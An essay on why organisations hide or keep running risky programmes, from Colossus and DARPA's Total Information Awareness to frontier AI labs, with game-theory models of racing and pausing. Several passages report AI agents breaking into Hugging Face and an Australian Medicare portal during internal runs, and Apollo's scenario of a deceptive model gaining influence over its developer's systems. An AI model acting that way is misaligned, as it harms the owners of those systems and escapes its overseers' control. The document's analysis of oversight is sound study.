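The total shutdown was also partly an accident. Americans lost Fable because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A company with a reliable nationality check could obey the same letter and keep serving its American customers, some of whom might use the jailbreak. Foreigners could turn to models made outside the United States, such as Kimi K2.7.

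Officials also can't count on the next company to give in so quickly. Anthropic had a share listing to protect and wanted its models back soon. A company with less to lose might go to court instead, and it would have a fair chance of winning because the letter's legal basis is in doubt.

A better legal basis would still leave a large gap, because an AI model can do harm before it has any customers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on unreleased research models, so an order to withdraw a product would not have applied to them. To prevent the attack, officials would have needed to know about the tests and have the power to stop them, and the voluntary review guaranteed neither.

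## Why organisations conceal programmes

An organisation may conceal a programme to prevent officials from stopping it, rivals from copying it, or critics from turning the public against it. But the organisation then gives up outside help in finding mistakes and public credit for its successes, and it risks a worse scandal if the secret gets out.

### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Hiding a result from rivals makes a lead last longer. Rivals benefit from hearing that a method works even if they learn none of the details, because they can spend money on it with more confidence. In the decision rule, this kind of secrecy raises B, the benefit of success.

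Hiding a programme from **critics** lowers L, since people cannot protest about one they have never heard of. Hiding it from **regulators** can lower c by sparing the organisation reviews and delays, and it also removes the risk of an order to stop. Governments also hide things from the companies they oversee, as American officials did with their unpublished framework for testing AI models.

The most serious drawback of concealment is probably the loss of outside review. Researchers who publish get criticism from strangers, some of whom are eager to prove them wrong. A small team working in secret has to find its own mistakes, so q, the chance of serious harm, may rise. Researchers also build their careers on published results, and a good one may leave an employer who doesn't let them publish.

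An example with invented numbers shows when a manager would accept these drawbacks. Suppose a disaster in an open programme would do the manager 100 units of harm. In a secret programme, a disaster that stays hidden does only 20 units, but one that comes out does 200, because people also blame the manager for the cover-up. If s is the chance that it comes out, a disaster does the manager 20 + 180s units of harm on average. The manager is therefore better off with secrecy if s is below 44%. If the lack of outside review also doubles the chance of a disaster, s must be below 17%.

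### Colossus and Turing's report

Britain hid its Colossus computers from foreign governments. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, designed them to help the codebreakers at Bletchley Park read the German army's most important messages. The first began work in early 1944, and ten were running by the end of the war in Europe. They were among the first large electronic computers, though they were not AI. Donald Michie, who later ran the AI laboratory in Edinburgh, worked with them as a young codebreaker.

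After the war the authorities dismantled most of the Colossus machines and ordered Flowers to destroy his drawings. They kept Colossus secret because Britain still wanted to read other countries' messages, and those countries might have changed their ciphers if they had known what such a machine could do. The public learned about it only in the 1970s.

Secrecy mainly deprived the machines' builders of credit. The American computer ENIAC, which the US Army unveiled in 1946, was regarded for decades as the first of its kind. According to a widely repeated story, Flowers asked a bank for a loan to build a similar machine, but the bank refused because it did not believe the machine would work, and he could not reveal that he had already built several. The technical loss was smaller than it might have been, because veterans such as the mathematician Max Newman moved to universities and brought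 their knowledge of what electronics could do.

Alan Turing's report "Intelligent Machinery" also went unpublished for years, though it was not a state secret. Turing wrote it in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory, a British government institution. He described networks of simple artificial neurons that began with random connections and learned through training, including a kind of reward and punishment. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, compared the report to a schoolboy's essay. The report was first published in 1968, 14 years after Turing's death.

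Darwin's decision not to publish the report was a managerial judgement. He apparently thought it was poor work, and nothing suggests that he wanted to hide its ideas. Turing was free to publish related ideas and did so in 1950, in his paper on whether machines can think. But other researchers lost access to the report, just as they would have if Darwin had kept it secret. In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built a trainable network of his own, the perceptron, apparently without having seen Turing's report.

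### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness (TIA) began as a public programme. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, John Poindexter, a retired admiral, and his friend Brian Sharkey proposed it to the US Defense Department. In January 2002 DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office, which Poindexter ran. He was a risky choice because he had played a central part in the Iran-Contra scandal as President Reagan's national security adviser. A jury had convicted him of misleading Congress, although an appeals court later overturned the verdict.

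Poindexter wanted to find terrorists through the records they left behind. The September 11 hijackers had taken flying lessons but showed no interest in taking off or landing, and had bought one-way tickets late and in cash. These actions were not necessarily illegal, but a computer that connected them might have raised the alarm in time, according to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). TIA's software was meant to search visa applications, car rentals, purchases of chemicals and many other records for suspicious patterns. Analysts would identify the people involved only after finding a pattern, and ordinary investigators would then take over.

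This meant searching the records of millions of innocent people, and even very accurate software would have wrongly flagged many of them. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 300 million are planning attacks. If the software catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 990 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people.

DARPA paid for research on protecting privacy. Engineers at PARC, a research centre in California, worked on a "privacy appliance" that would stand between the analysts and the data. It would give analysts a general answer first, release names only to authorised users and keep a permanent record of every search.

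Even the programme's size was hard to establish. Edward Aldridge, a senior Pentagon official, put its 2003 funding at $10 million, while a privacy group calculated $112 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* explains that Aldridge's figure covered only the work of joining the parts into one system. The projects in Poindexter's office cost $137.5 million in total, and DARPA's director counted all of it as TIA. An organisation under attack can use such a loose definition to make a programme look small, and later to announce truthfully that the programme has ended while most of its parts survive.

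### The outcry

In November 2002 the New York Times columnist William Safire warned that Poindexter wanted to "snoop on every public and private act of every American". Other newspapers took up the story within hours. According to City Journal's *What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, which defends TIA, Safire claimed that the system was only weeks from completion. DARPA expected to need three to five years just to build a prototype.

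In February 2003 Congress adopted a proposal by Senator Ron Wyden that gave the administration 90 days to explain the Total Information Awareness programme or lose its funding. In its report to Congress in May, DARPA (2003) called the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. DARPA changed the name to ease public concern, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003).

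Renaming the programme did little good. That summer Wyden and others found out that the same office was planning an online market where people could bet on terrorist attacks. Poindexter had to resign in August. Stewart Baker, a Washington lawyer, observed that Poindexter was the only person to lose a job because of September 11. An official who noticed this would have had good reason to keep the next such programme quiet.

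The Inspector General's auditors reported in December that the technology could be valuable, but they criticised DARPA for failing to assess the risks before building the system. They did not accuse it of violating anyone's privacy. DARPA replied that it had tested its tools only on artificial data and information from normal intelligence work, and that no rule required an assessment. A committee appointed by the Pentagon was harsher and thought DARPA had "stumbled badly" and lost credibility with Congress and the public, according to ASIS International's *Digging Deeper into Data Mining* (2004), although the committee still considered data mining vital.

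### How the halt became concealment

Congress ended the Terrorism Information Awareness (TIA) programme on 25 September 2003. "The lights are out," Wyden told Government Executive (*Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, 2003). The Senate voted 95 to 0, but the vote was on the entire $368 billion defence budget, so it does not show that every senator objected to TIA.

Congress barred every federal agency from spending money on TIA, its individual components or "any successor program", but the same section exempted certain "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism (*Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*, 2003, as printed in the Congressional Record). A classified annex described these tools. Agencies could use them only for military operations abroad or for foreign intelligence work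 conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

Congress also let DARPA continue some less controversial projects openly, such as translation software and war games. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* counted eight of them, for which DARPA had requested $51.2 million, about 30% of the office's planned budget for 2004. (The Inspector General counted four, probably because the law lists the language projects as one item.) David Sobel, a lawyer at a privacy group, told the magazine that closing the office did not end the government's data-mining projects but "drives them underground".

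He was largely right. Two of TIA's most important parts went to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a unit at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. *Controversial counter-terror program lives on* (Harris, 2006) reported that officials had renamed the projects, apparently to hide what they were, and that funding often continued under the same contracts.

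The first was the prototype that tied TIA's tools together. DARPA had given the consulting firm Hicks & Associates a $19 million contract to build it. After the vote, Sharkey, who now worked there, emailed his subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that the work would be called Basketball. Another employee reminded staff to describe TIA as terminated. The second was Genoa II, which was supposed to help analysts and policymakers anticipate attacks and was renamed Topsail.

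National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006), the full version of Harris's article, shows how poorly the new names hid the work. A public Defense Department document described Basketball in exactly the same words as the original TIA contract. A press release about a $3.7 million Topsail contract in October 2005 repeated the old description of Genoa II almost word for word.

These public documents matter because much of the other evidence comes from Harris. The National Research Council's account of the transfer is nearly a copy of his. *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes a Technology Review report that the annex saved the technologies if other agencies took them over, but Technology Review also credited National Journal. Harris relied partly on unnamed intelligence sources, but the contracts and emails make his main claim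 convincing.

The concealment was partial. Anyone who read the law could see that some kind of work would continue, and by early 2004 many analysts assumed that it had. They did not know which projects had survived, what the projects were called or who ran them. At least the lawmakers who wrote the annex had agreed to an exemption, so the agencies were not simply defying Congress.

The arrangement suited those lawmakers because they kept most of B, a better chance of preventing an attack, while the public closure of the office reduced L, the anger of voters. This can be defended as an honest compromise, because the main objection to TIA was that it would spy on Americans and the exemption covered only foreign intelligence. Wyden defended the exemption on those grounds in 2003. But outsiders could no longer check whether the agencies kept to that limit. By 2006 the NSA was being criticised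 for eavesdropping on people in the United States without warrants. The documents do not show that it used TIA's tools for this, and its spokesman would neither confirm nor deny that the projects existed.

The funding cut also ended PARC's research on the privacy appliance, which could have protected privacy, and the prototype's privacy features may not have survived the move to the NSA. The National Research Council concluded that Congress had pushed data mining out of public view, freed it from the earlier legal restrictions and weakened the debate about its limits. The first and last points are persuasive, but the second is a little unfair, because Congress did put new limits on how agencies could use the tools. People who had campaigned against TIA because of privacy got a version with less privacy research and almost no public oversight.

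### LifeLog

DARPA ended its LifeLog programme without any order from Congress. Douglas Gage, who created it, wanted to build an electronic diary that would record what a person saw, heard, read and bought. Software would work out the person's habits and relationships. DARPA hoped the data would help it develop an artificial secretary that learned by watching its user. The researchers were supposed to test the system on themselves, with cameras, satellite tracking and medical sensors.

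Steven Aftergood, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, said that LifeLog could become "TIA cubed". Gage replied that users would decide what to record and who could see it, and that critics had mistaken research on interpreting data for a plan to collect it. He was still evaluating proposals when DARPA's director, Tony Tether, cancelled the programme in late January 2004.

DARPA's only stated reason for cancelling LifeLog was "a change in priorities", according to *LifeLog Dead* (2004). Gage thought that Tether had suffered so much over TIA that he could not face another controversy. Gage called the cancellation "collateral damage" in an interview for Trench Art's *Twenty-One Years Ago, the U.S. Military Tried to Record Whole Human Lives*. He had lost his programme and soon his job, so he was not a neutral witness. But Aftergood, who had opposed him, also called cancellation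 "the path of least resistance". DARPA's related work on software secretaries went on as planned, which suggests that its priorities had not changed much.

A similar idea returned within eight months. *Pentagon's LifeLog Revived?* (2004) describes ASSIST, which was to use sensors in soldiers' equipment to record what they saw, said and did in combat. The Pentagon publicly announced this project, and reduced the objections by recording soldiers at work instead of people's whole lives.

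Facebook started on 4 February 2004, the day the press reported the end of DARPA's LifeLog, and a conspiracy theory still claims that LifeLog became Facebook. There is no evidence for this, but fewer people might have believed it if DARPA had explained its decision more fully in 2004.

### Models that only their makers use

Companies usually let employees use a new AI model before announcing it. Most of this secrecy is ordinary commercial confidentiality, since describing every unfinished model would help competitors. The secrecy matters more when the model is powerful enough to speed up research or affect people outside the company.

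In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, considered what could happen when a company uses its best model to help develop the next one. Each better model would speed up the work again, widening the gap between what the company has and what the public knows about. A deceptive model could gain influence over the company's computers and its future models. Even if the models did as they were told, a few executives could acquire a great deal of power before anybody else noticed. Apollo recommended that companies extend their safety rules to internal use, control who may use such models and for what, and share some information with governments.

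Some of this remains speculative. A company also has strong reasons to release a good model, because it needs customers to pay for its computers, and a secret known to hundreds of engineers may not last long. But Apollo was right to worry about rules written only for released products. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health portal that held statistics for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of the company's public models.

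### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

The agent had first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency. The dates below are in Australian time. Most come from documents the government gave to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes.

| Date | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
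| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

For about the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found the incident while searching through billions of past training and test runs. For the next 29 days, it knew about the incident and did not tell the Australian government, which was concealment whatever the motive.

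Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that staff had treated the break-in as a technical matter and wanted to deal with technical counterparts. This would explain why they wrote to an address for tips from the public instead of calling a minister.

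Kwon's account is plausible. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email, so a company determined to hide it could have said nothing. The email also stated plainly that an OpenAI model was responsible. But the company was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack in August and had little reason to announce another one quickly. A month is also a long time to check facts when a short warning would have let the agency start repairing the fault.

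OpenAI has since promised to notify victims immediately, even with partial information. When an agent broke into a New South Wales government system shortly before the hearing, the company reported it within 48 hours. Better monitoring helped, because staff no longer had to find the incident in old records. The faster report therefore does not prove that OpenAI could have acted as quickly in June, although it could have done so on 12 August.

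Kwon said that OpenAI would support a law requiring companies to report such incidents, and Australia is considering one. Such a law would also need to cover searching for incidents, because a company that has to report only those it knows about can save a lot of money and avoid embarrassment by not looking for them. OpenAI's review of past runs costs more than $500,000 a day and uses about 7,000 specialised processors.

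### What staff may say

Employees are often the only people who can reveal a secret programme, so an organisation that wants to hide one has a reason to limit what they say. Suppose that 50 people know about a hidden disaster and each has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will talk is 64%. If the threat of losing money cuts each person's chance to 0.5%, the combined chance falls to 22%. The manager in the earlier example, who would choose secrecy only if the risk of exposure was below 44%, would then choose it.

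OpenAI used such a threat until 2024. In May of that year Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or mention that they had signed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some made up most of what they owned. Sam Altman apologised and said that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with similar terms and his signature, though he may not have read them closely. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

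It is hard to know what these agreements suppressed. Many of the people who signed them may have had nothing damaging to say, and ordinary trade secret rules would have covered technical details anyway. But a promise never to criticise a company protects its reputation rather than its inventions, so competition with rivals does not explain it well.

The evidence is less clear for the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni published a letter on 8 October warning that the dismissals would discourage others from raising concerns. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real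 reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking company secrets.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter, without saying what it was. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns and said the company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement. The dismissed researchers also said they were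 not the source of a recent news article about security worries at OpenAI, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling technical secrets, and it may have private reasons for not publishing the details of a dismissal. The researchers had lost their jobs and wanted to defend their reputations. Both accounts could be partly true if the three broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less troublesome employees.

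Whichever account is right, the effect on their former colleagues may be the same. Employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure how to avoid it, so their safest course is to tell outside investigators less. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing exactly what staff may share with groups such as METR, without discussing anyone's case. This matters more while most oversight is voluntary. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the White House's agreement with AI companies was "no substitute for hard law".

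### Does secrecy make a halt easier?

An organisation can stop a secret programme without explaining itself to customers, shareholders or voters. A director who would keep a public programme going to avoid an embarrassing cancellation can therefore end a secret one. DARPA's leaders let Strategic Computing fade away partly because formally ending it would have raised awkward questions in Congress. By contrast, Topsail was quietly running out of money by February 2006, and nobody outside seems to have objected. OpenAI likewise paused its long-running model inside the company weeks before it told the public.

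But secrecy also removes the pressure to halt a programme, because everyone who knows about it has a reason to continue and the people it may harm do not know that they should object. In the first example of the decision rule, secrecy was enough to make even the nervous manager carry on.

TIA comes closest to testing whether secrecy protects a programme, because some of its projects ran first in public and then in secret. They lasted about ten months in public after Safire's column. Once they were secret, Basketball kept its funding for at least another year, and Topsail received a new contract two years after the ban. The comparison is imperfect because Congress had also limited the tools to foreign targets, which removed part of the case against them. Still, it suggests that secrecy protected the work from a halt that outsiders wanted, but not from one caused by lack of money.

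Secrecy therefore seems to help decision-makers follow their own interests. It makes a halt easier when insiders want one and less likely when only outsiders do. Nobody can count how often each happens, because a programme that an organisation starts, runs and ends in secret may leave no public record.

A partial remedy is to let a few trusted outsiders see what the public cannot, as legislatures do with their intelligence committees. Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On* replays a question that Wyden, who sat on the Senate's committee, put to intelligence chiefs in February 2006. He asked whether Poindexter's projects had moved to other agencies. Two said they did not know. The third, Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until the previous year, asked to answer in closed session.

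## Why organisations keep going

An organisation that hides a programme usually wants the work to continue, and the benefit of success is only part of the reason. The people in charge may have staked their reputations on the work, investors may have paid for it in advance, and a halt may give the market to a competitor or a military advantage to another country. These pressures can keep an organisation going even when its leaders have serious doubts.

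### Money already spent

The decision rule leaves out money already spent, because no choice can recover it, but people often find it hard to ignore. When people put more into a failing project because of what they have already put in, psychologists call it **escalation of commitment**.

Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a struggling company. Half chose which of two divisions should get an extra $10 million for research. The others read that a predecessor had made the choice. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well over the next five years, and the rest that it had done badly. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

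Students who had picked a division themselves and then saw it fail gave it about $13 million of the new money. The other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million on average. Failure therefore made little difference unless students had made the original choice themselves. Those students probably spent more because giving up would have meant admitting a mistake.

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer found a similar effect in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They asked people to imagine running a company that had spent 90% of its budget on a plane that radar could not detect, when a competitor began selling a better one. About 85% would have spent the last $1 million to finish the plane. When the company had not started work on the plane, only 17% would have spent $1 million on it.

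These decisions were imaginary, with no real jobs or money at risk, but DARPA's history fits the results. George Heilmeier ended a speech programme that an earlier official had promised, and Jacob Schwartz cut back Strategic Computing soon after he inherited it. Both had other reasons, but neither had to admit a mistake of his own. A halt may therefore be more likely when leadership changes.

Finishing an expensive project can make sense even when starting it was a mistake. Suppose that training a model costs 100 and will bring in 40. If the company has already spent 70, it should pay the remaining 30 to earn 40. A useful test is whether a new manager with no stake in the original decision would pay the rest.

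### Investors and long contracts

Frontier companies have also committed to large future payments. Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) cite in *Who Can Say No?*. They argue that this money "bets on speed" and prevents the companies from slowing down.

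Contracts to pay for computers could leave a company unable to afford a long pause. In an example with invented numbers, a company is contracted to pay 50 a year for computers. It earns 60 a year while it keeps releasing better models, but would earn only 45 during a long pause. The payments would then make it run out of money, even though it could otherwise survive on 45.

Contracts of this size make a halt of a year or more much harder, but they do little to prevent one of a few weeks, because a company can use its computers to serve existing customers while training is on hold.

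Shareholders add to the pressure. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes an "outright race to win market share and attract investor cash", and notes that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic also warned in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. The warning shows that the directors expected slower progress to cost money, but not that they regretted their safety measures, because companies routinely list every risk they can think of in a prospectus.

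A company can avoid some of this pressure by staying private for longer. Sam Altman said in September 2026 that it would be "ill-advised" to list OpenAI's shares that year, given concerns about AI safety, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. This may have changed OpenAI's plans little, because its finance chief had already told staff that a listing could come as early as 2027.

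### A game between two firms

The reason AI companies mention most for continuing is that a rival would gain if they stopped. This reason is easiest to examine in a simple game, again with invented numbers.

Suppose two firms share a market worth 100 a year. If they develop AI at the same speed, each earns 50. If one races while the other pauses, the racer earns 80 and the other earns 20. Racing can also cause a disaster that costs each firm 100, whoever is to blame. The chance of disaster is zero if both pause, 15% if one races and 20% if both race. The second racer adds only five percentage points because most of the danger comes from the most advanced model.

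The table shows what each firm can expect after subtracting the average loss from a disaster. Firm A's result comes first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | 5, 65 |
| **A races** | 65, 5 | 30, 30 |

Organisations A and B, each choosing whether to race or pause, face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B pauses (65 rather than 50) or races (30 rather than 5). The same is true for B, so both race and get 30 each, although both would have got 50 if they had paused.

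A larger loss from the disaster changes the best reply, even if everything else stays the same.

| Each firm's loss from a disaster | Best reply if the rival pauses | Best reply if the rival races | Stable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Race (65 against 50) | Race (30 against 5) | Both race |
| 300 | Pause (50 against 35) | Race (−10 against −25) | Both pause or both race |
| 700 | Pause (50 against −25) | Pause (−85 against −90) | Both pause |

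Once the loss passes 200, a firm prefers to pause if its rival does. But the loss has to pass 600 before the firm will pause while its rival races, because pausing alone reduces the danger only from 20% to 15%. Between 200 and 600, each firm wants to do whatever the other does. A joint pause can then last without either firm being generous, but only if each believes that the other has really stopped.

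A loss of 600 equals twelve years of profit at 50 a year. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so public harm beyond that amount does not affect its decision unless its executives care about the public or fear for their own lives. The company's loss may therefore be too small to stop either firm, even when society would clearly want both to stop.

Repetition makes cooperation easier. Suppose the firms play the first version every year, and each pauses until the other cheats, then races for ever. Cheating gains a firm 15 in the first year and costs it 20 in every later year. The firm will keep its word if it values next year's profit at 43% or more of this year's. If the rival takes two years to notice the cheating, the threshold rises to 65%.

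### When both firms would slow down

The repeated game leaves out the possibility that a cheat gains a lasting lead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. A firm's profits grow as its own AI improves and shrink, by a smaller amount, as its rival's improves. A safety threshold represents the most capable AI system that people know how to handle. It rises at a steady speed that is slower than the firms' top speed. No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a continuous risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

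The firms can either race at top speed or pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as the threshold. The result depends on how dangerous racing is. At low risk, both firms race. At medium risk, it is stable for both to race and also stable for both to pace themselves, as in the middle row of the table. At high risk, pacing is stable but constant racing by both firms is not.

Suppose, for illustration, that racing increases a firm's own profits by 20% a year, that a racing rival reduces them by 10%, and that the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both pace, profits grow by 5%. Pacing together therefore gives up 5 percentage points of growth, so the firms can sustain it if the risk of disaster above the threshold is at least 5% a year. A firm that slows down alone gives up 10 percentage points, so constant racing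 by both is stable up to a risk of 10% a year.

Even at medium risk, the firms will not always stop. Suppose the risk is 9% a year, the firms have equal capabilities, and each discounts future profits by 30% a year. Firms slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up. But they forgo growth while they wait, and the danger remains because the models they have already built are still too advanced. With these numbers, they will wait up to about 15 months. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, both race, so the firms are least willing to stop when they have gone furthest beyond what they can handle.

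Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival sees the new model. In the same example, pacing survives if each firm discovers the other's progress within about six years when the risk is 9%, or within about ten months when it is 6%. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside a company and can report its progress before it releases a model.

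The model optimistically assumes that each firm acts as a single decision-maker and plans for the long term, and that both firms know where the safety threshold is, although real companies disagree about that. It pessimistically assumes that pausing does nothing to speed up safety research and that the firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to cooperate if they also cared about society's losses.

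### Three laboratories and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much competition speeds up development. He models three AI laboratories competing during what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate programming and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety, and the remainder serves customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys all three businesses. If they survive, one of them wins a large commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chances of winning it.

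| | Computing spent on making models more capable | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to 0.06% alone | 35% at the other two | – | 57% |
| A common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule is the one that would maximise the three laboratories' combined profit, so it is not necessarily the best rule for society. If every laboratory also spent 25% of its computing on safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6% in a race and 4.1% under the common rule.

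An extra month of delay gives safety researchers more time but postpones the profits. Under a rule that binds them all, the laboratories accept the month if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25%, which is just enough to make up for the wait. A racing laboratory accepts it only if the reduction is at least 8.3%. Most of the difference, 7.5 percentage points, comes from the fear of losing the prize. Another 0.5 points arise because each laboratory considers only a third of the danger it creates.

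The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that his model would reproduce a race at that speed. The 69 months and 5.8% depend on these assumptions, so none of the figures is a forecast. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, but the direction also depends on the assumption that extra time makes AI safer. Without any safety learning, a delay in this model would only prolong the danger.

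Gan also leaves out laboratories' income from customers during the takeoff period. A real company would struggle to explain to investors why it had almost stopped improving its products for nearly six years. The version with a 12-month limit is probably closer to what a government could impose, and it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

### Who could refuse?

Rosenbacke and colleagues make an institutional argument without a mathematical model. They say each company can slow itself but not the others, investors reward speed, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. Even if each acts in good faith, together they move faster than any of them thinks wise, because nobody is in a position to refuse.

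*Who Can Say No?* reaches a gloomier conclusion than Fudenberg and Koh, mainly because the two papers treat a rival's response differently. In *Who Can Say No?* a company that pauses loses its place while the others carry on. Fudenberg and Koh let the rival watch and respond. If the rival also stands to lose everything in a disaster, it may slow down once it sees that it can do so safely. One company's restraint can then lead the other to hold back, even with no authority above them.

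But Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful partly because they assume that firms stop as soon as stopping is profitable. That assumption excludes the problem that worries Rosenbacke and colleagues. In a real company, somebody has to notice the danger, persuade the chief executive and perhaps overrule a team that has worked on the model for a year. OpenAI's engineers saw signs of trouble in May 2026, but the company did not understand the signs until July.

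Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every important decision should have a named owner, that an independent supervisor inside each company should be able to stop certain work, and that companies should publish how long each new system took to build and how long it took to check. A company could start publishing these times without slowing down or waiting for its rivals, so the usual objection about competition is weak. Rosenbacke and colleagues also examined 50 older safeguards, from referees to bank supervision, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted. This is encouraging, but the list includes only safeguards that survived, so it doesn't show how many similar attempts failed.

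Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, describes how the power to refuse can disappear inside a company. He draws on public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to argue that competition leaves reviewers with less time and authority, even when the company keeps its ethics policies and committees. His explanation is plausible, but public documents are weak evidence of what happened in private meetings, and he did not set out to test cause and effect.

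### Calls for a slower pace

Anthropic's promises have changed as the two-firm game would suggest. In 2023 it promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It later made what Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept", offering to slow down if every rival did the same.

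Each condition makes sense for a single company. A firm with a lead can lose a few weeks and still be ahead, and a firm that stops along with its rivals does not fall behind them. But if every company waits for the others, none will stop, even when all of them would prefer a joint pause.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies tried to end this stalemate by signing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, it called on the US government to back international work on the tools that a slower pace would require.

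Dario Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work among their employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

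Admitting evaluators is the easiest of these steps for a company acting alone, because it can do so without slowing down. Evaluators could still matter a great deal, since they would help rivals trust one another. Agreeing on speed is harder, because competition law may prohibit rivals from jointly holding back their products. Amodei wanted the government's help with this.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. The next day he added that companies could begin without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Elon Musk, who rents Anthropic much of its computing power and so had little reason to criticise it, wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed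 its own Muse model over safety and security, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

Critics noted that a general slowdown could protect the leader's position, and Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. His support for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence that he was making a sacrifice. But Anthropic's possible gain does not show that he was wrong about the danger, and Altman also supported the idea, although his company would presumably have preferred to catch up first.

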